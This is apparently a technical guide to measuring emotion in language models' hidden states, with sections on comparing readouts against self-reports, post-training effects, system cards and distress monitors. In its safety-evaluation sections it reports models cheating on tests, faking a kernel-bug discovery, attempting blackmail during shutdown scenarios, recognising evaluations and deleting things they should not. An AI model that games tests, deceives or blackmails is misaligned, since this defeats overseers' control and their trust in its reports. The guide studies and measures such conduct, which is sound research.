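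Language affects word lists as well as directions, so a mood lexicon needs words from several languages even for English text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a safety test in which an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results in English. The J-lens returned "fake", "fraud" and "injection", along with the Chinese character for "fake", which an English-only list would have missed.

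When the readout is used in a new domain, the main risk is an unsuitable baseline. Sofroniew and colleagues found high "panicked" readings in training transcripts where a computer interface was stuck or the data contradicted itself. If the readings are scaled against casual chat, routine work in office software might also score high on "panicked".

*Quantised* weights are rounded to fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. The rounding changes every hidden state slightly, so its effect on mood scores needs to be measured. If 500 passages keep nearly the same order in the original and quantised models but every score rises by 0.5, new scaling would correct the shift. If the order changes and the scores no longer separate the labelled passages, the readout needs refitting.

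### Comparing a readout with self-report

An experimenter can compare a model's answer about how it feels with the readout from its hidden states to see where they disagree. The J-space valence study used 1,260 prompts for development and 120 for this comparison. The development set combined 105 tasks with three framings (positive, neutral and threatening) and four versions of the user's mood (positive, neutral, negative and unmentioned). The comparison set had the same structure but only ten tasks.

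After each prompt, the researchers asked the model to say in one word how the first message "sat" with it: positive, neutral or distressed. They compared this answer, and the classification from the lens's word counts, with the framing they had used. The table shows how often each matched.

| Model | Lens metric | Self-report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.736 | 0.436 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.636 | 0.300 |
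| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.764 | 0.500 |

All six figures correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 110, not 120. The researchers mention that the metric couldn't score a few prompts because they had no framing sentence, and excluding ten prompts would explain the figures. With three equally common framings, guessing would give 0.333, so Mistral's answers matched the framing about as often as guesses would.

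On average, Gemma's self-reports were more positive than the metric, and Mistral's were more negative. The researchers correctly conclude that the metric fits the framing better than self-reports do. But this better fit doesn't show that the self-reports are false, because the framing is part of the prompt, not an independent measure of the model's state.

Scoring measures by how often they match the prompt's framing can rank a worse measure above a better one. Suppose 40 prompts contain threats, but only 10 of those threats distress the model. A perfectly accurate self-report would be "distressed" in 10 cases and match the framing 25% of the time. A metric that indicated distress for every threat would match the framing 100% of the time but be wrong about the model's state in 30 cases.

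The scoring also counts some reasonable answers as errors. Mistral and Qwen often reported distress when the user was in a bad mood but the framing was neutral or positive. These answers were marked wrong, although a miserable message might well "sit" badly with its reader. Because the correct answers don't depend on the user's mood, the scoring favors the metric, whose distress score is largely unaffected by that mood. In the development set, a threat raised the score 15 times as much as the user's bad mood did.

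The metric also had an advantage because the researchers chose its layers and cut-offs to recover the framing, while each self-report was a single word with no tuning. They could have recorded the probabilities of "positive", "neutral" and "distressed" and fitted cut-offs to those too. Even with tuning, the metric was less accurate on Gemma in the comparison than on held-out development prompts, where its accuracy was 0.867.

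Timing might explain part of the gap. The metric covered the framing sentence, but the self-report came after the task, when the difference in the lens readings had mostly faded. The researchers raised this possibility but didn't test it.

They also checked whether the lens was copying emotional words from the prompt. Listed words that were absent from the prompt outnumbered copied ones by 984 to 1. This rules out copying but not association, since a sentence about replacing the model could bring "failure" to the top of the lens's list much as "bread" brings up "butter". A simple classifier that sees only the framing sentence would probably match the framing almost every time, but its output would not be evidence of the model's mood.

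### Self-reports as numbers

A better comparison needs a measure of the hidden state that doesn't come from the experimental condition. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared numerical self-reports with fitted directions. They generated 40 ten-turn conversations between Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and a simulated user on everyday topics such as meal planning. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question in a fresh copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

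The directions were fitted with contrasting system prompts, as in *Don't Ask*, and the projections were averaged over the Assistant's last reply before the rating question. The order matters because asking for a rating can shift the reading.

The model's most likely answers were nearly useless, because it kept repeating the same number. For impulsivity, the rating didn't vary at all between conversations in the first eight turns. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits to compute an expected rating:

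expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, it would answer "7", and the expected rating is 7.4. If the other 0.4 goes to 6 instead, the model would still answer "7", but the expected rating is 6.6.

The next table compares these expected ratings with the directions. The first column of numbers gives the rank correlation across 400 observations. The second gives the share of variation in the ratings that a never-decreasing curve explains. The third gives the average change in the rating per unit of steering along the direction, over a range from −4 to 4.

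| State | Rank correlation | Variation explained | Rating points per unit of steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest | 0.76 | 54% | 0.25 |
| Happiness | 0.68 | 48% | 0.19 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 31% | 0.07 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 12% | 0.40 |

Random directions of the same length had correlations between −0.11 and 0.17, none significant. Ratings and readings could also agree just because both drift as a conversation goes on, so Martorell and Bianchi checked each turn separately. In the first turn, the correlations were already 0.52 to 0.65 for every state except focus, whose correlation of 0.26 was not significant.

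Focus had the weakest correlation but the largest steering effect. These results can differ because steering tests whether moving the hidden state along a direction changes the rating, while the correlation measures how closely the readout and the rating vary together in ordinary conversations.

Martorell and Bianchi call this relationship introspection, meaning that the rating follows the internal direction and changes when they change it. They make no claim about experience. They accept that some of the agreement may come from the conversation itself, since a model could infer from the transcript how interested an assistant ought to sound. But steering changes the rating while the transcript stays the same, which is evidence that the transcript doesn't explain all of the agreement. A control question would strengthen this evidence. If adding the "happy" direction also raised the model's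 rating of how sad it is, or of how spicy a curry is, the direction might simply make high numbers more likely.

The results varied widely between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlations were 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but −0.23 for focus and close to zero for impulsivity. Steering also moved the rating the wrong way for focus in the 1B model and for impulsivity in the 8B model. Martorell and Bianchi had tuned their prompts and questions on the 3B model, so the same recipe may have produced poor directions in the other models. A readout refitted on a new model therefore still needs to be validated there, even if the recipe has worked before.

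They excluded those two cases from the average variation explained, which was 12%, 37% and 61% for the 1B, 3B and 8B models. With the two cases included, the averages would be 9%, 37% and 46%. The average rises with model size either way, but the exclusion makes the rise steeper. It also removes cases in which the rating and the direction disagree, so the remaining agreement is partly a result of the selection. A report should include both sets of averages.

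When a readout and a self-report disagree, either could be wrong, or they may measure different things. A third measure can help, such as whether the model gives up on a task sooner or avoids similar tasks later. The researcher should state in advance which result would count against the readout and which against the self-report.

### Readings in safety evaluations

Mood readings are more useful if they reveal something about behaviour that the transcript doesn't show. Sofroniew and colleagues applied their directions to those 6,000 evaluation transcripts, ranked the transcripts by average reading on the Assistant's tokens, and examined the top fifty for each emotion. In one, a user asked about an attached contract, but no file was attached. The "surprised" reading stayed low on the user's message and jumped when Claude noticed in its reasoning that the file was missing.

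On the programming task that required summing lists impossibly fast, the "desperate" reading started low and rose with each failed test. It was high while Claude considered exploiting the pattern in the test lists, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. A control would be a hard task that Claude eventually solves honestly. If the reading rises just as much there, it tracks repeated failure and provides little evidence about cheating.

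A reading can easily reflect the emotion of someone other than the Assistant. In the blackmail transcript, one of the sharpest rises in "desperate" came as Claude read an email in which Kyle, the executive, begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. The reading was also high later, in Claude's own reasoning about the shutdown, and those tokens are better evidence about the Assistant.

The J-lens reading of "panic" comes from a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. When it failed, it decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "panic" appeared at the comma where Claude changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before Claude had written anything suggesting deception.

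The paper treats "panic" as an emotional reaction, but the word could have come from the subject of the task, since "kernel panic" is the standard term for an operating-system crash. A researcher could test this by counting how often "panic" appears when Claude looks for kernel bugs without faking one, and by checking whether an independently fitted "afraid" direction also rises at that comma. "Fake" has no such technical meaning here, so it is the more convincing of the two readings.

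Another experiment in the paper is a better template for a mood study, though it concerns deception. It used a fixed word list and a baseline model, so nobody had to decide afterwards which words were interesting. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten, across 40 ordinary coding prompts, three token positions and four checkpoints. One checkpoint was a baseline without the training that led the others to cheat. At the position of the word "I" at the start of the reply, the listed words were common in the other three checkpoints and almost absent in the baseline. The signal was weaker when averaged over the first 20 tokens of the reply.

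During an evaluation, the model may recognise that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which Claude stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180. A low fear score in a staged emergency may therefore mean that the model has recognised that the emergency is staged. The valence study checked only ten of Qwen's written reasoning traces for such recognition and found no sign of it, but recognition need not appear in writing.

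### Before and after post-training

*Post-training* turns a base model, which continues any text, into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether it also changes the emotion readings. They gave the base and final versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same neutral and emotionally challenging prompts, and measured the cosine between the emotion directions and the hidden state at the colon before the reply. They used the same directions for both models and stated their assumption that the directions mean the same thing in each.

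Readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" rose, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" fell. The models' replies changed in the same direction. When asked about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the base model wrote that it would accept the decision, while the final model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on challenging prompts. The team concludes that post-training shifts the readings in much the same way whatever the context. But the correlation could also have a less interesting cause. Post-training makes the colon mark the point where the Assistant takes over, which could move every hidden state there by a constant amount. That shift would have some projection onto each emotion direction, so it would change neutral and challenging readings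 alike.

Subtracting each model's neutral readings would separate the two parts. Take these invented cosines for "gloomy":

| Prompts | Base model | Final model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Challenging | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Only 0.01 of the change is specific to challenging prompts. The other 0.03 could mean that the Assistant is gloomier in general or that the model represents the colon differently. Reading labelled passages at the same position in both models would help distinguish these explanations.

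Post-training can also change whose reaction the hidden state at a given token reflects. In the Tylenol test, whatever the dose, the J-lens on a base model returned "pain", "now" and "feels" while the user was still describing their relief. At the same word, the post-trained model's lens returned "safe" for 1,000 mg and "dangerous" for 8,000 mg. Across nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "sympathy" ranked higher on the user's message in the post-trained model, although both models then wrote sympathetic replies. A word list that measures the user's feelings on the user's message in a base model may partly measure the Assistant's reaction in the post-trained model.

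### Emotion readings in system cards

Developers have begun to include such readings in *system cards*, the reports they publish on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses fitted directions, which it calls emotion probes, alongside self-reports and behaviour in its chapter on the model's welfare. It describes the model as the most psychologically settled the company had trained, and states that Anthropic remains deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally.

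*Emotion Probes*, part of an unofficial guide to the card, describes readings taken at the last token before the model's reply to each of 450 questions about its own circumstances. *Section 5*, from the same guide, reports correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 between these readings and another language model's judgement of the emotion expressed, which means the two share 3% to 21% of their variation. The match could be weak because the readings capture something the text conceals or because they are noisy, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

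The guide is inconsistent on the main result. Its text describes more positive emotion on questions about the model's own situation than on messages from distressed users, but a figure caption describes a distinctively negative "joy" reading on those questions. Anyone citing the result should check the card's own plot.

The behavioural findings for Mythos Preview suggest that a single distress score could miss harmful behaviour that occurs when positive emotions are strong. As in Sonnet 4.5, the "desperation" reading rose before the model cheated on tasks and dropped when it found a shortcut. But strengthening positive emotions made destructive actions, such as deleting things it shouldn't, more common, while strengthening negative emotions made them rarer.

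Emotion readings also appear in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2*. Another commentary, *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, warns that developers who rely on self-reports and emotion readings may end up optimising those measures instead of the welfare they are meant to track. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that training a model not to express negative emotions could teach it to conceal them. Once a developer trains against a readout or selects models by it, the earlier validation no longer applies, because the model may have learned to lower the score without changing anything else.

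### A monitor for rare cases

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion directions during deployment, so that a strong "desperate" or "angry" reading could trigger extra checks or human review. The usefulness of these alarms depends on how rare the target is.

Suppose 2% of conversations contain what trained reviewers would call distress in the Assistant's replies. A readout flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations:

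| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No distress | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, about one in four, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of distressed and ordinary conversations, 94% of the same readout's alarms would be correct. That figure is accurate for the balanced set, but the people reviewing the alarms need to know what share are correct in the conversations being monitored.

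A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are correct but misses more cases. If it flags 60% of the distressed conversations and 1% of the others, 120 of 218 alarms (55%) are correct, and the monitor misses 80 cases instead of 40. A second check with the original error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 25% to 84% if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two directions fitted to the same stories won't have independent errors. A human reader or a self-report is a better second check, though neither is fully independent, since both depend on the same conversation.

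The rates must also refer to the unit that triggers the alarm. If 5% is the false-alarm rate for one reply, a calm conversation with 20 replies has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent, and a lower chance if they cluster in the same conversations. Running the monitor on whole ordinary conversations measures the actual rate.

### A reporting checklist

A report should include the choices fixed in advance, any departures from them, the number of exclusions in each condition, and a separate test for each claim.

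| Claim | Test to report |
| --- | --- |
| The lens is computed correctly | Identity-matrix and finite-difference checks, and agreement between lenses fitted on two halves of the corpus |
| The score follows emotion, not wording or topic | Matched texts from a new source, with a word-counting classifier for comparison |
| The score is specific to fear | Texts with other, equally unpleasant emotions |
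| The emotion is the Assistant's | Conversations in which the user and the Assistant have different emotions |
| The readout works in this model, language or domain | Labelled passages from that setting, with results for each source |
| The model uses the representation | Steering or ablation that changes behaviour more than random changes of equal size |
| The readout is more accurate than self-report | A third measure that neither was tuned to match |
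| Post-training changed the mood | Both models scored with both sets of directions, on neutral and emotional prompts |
| A given share of alarms is correct | Detection and false-alarm rates on whole conversations, and how common the target is in real use |
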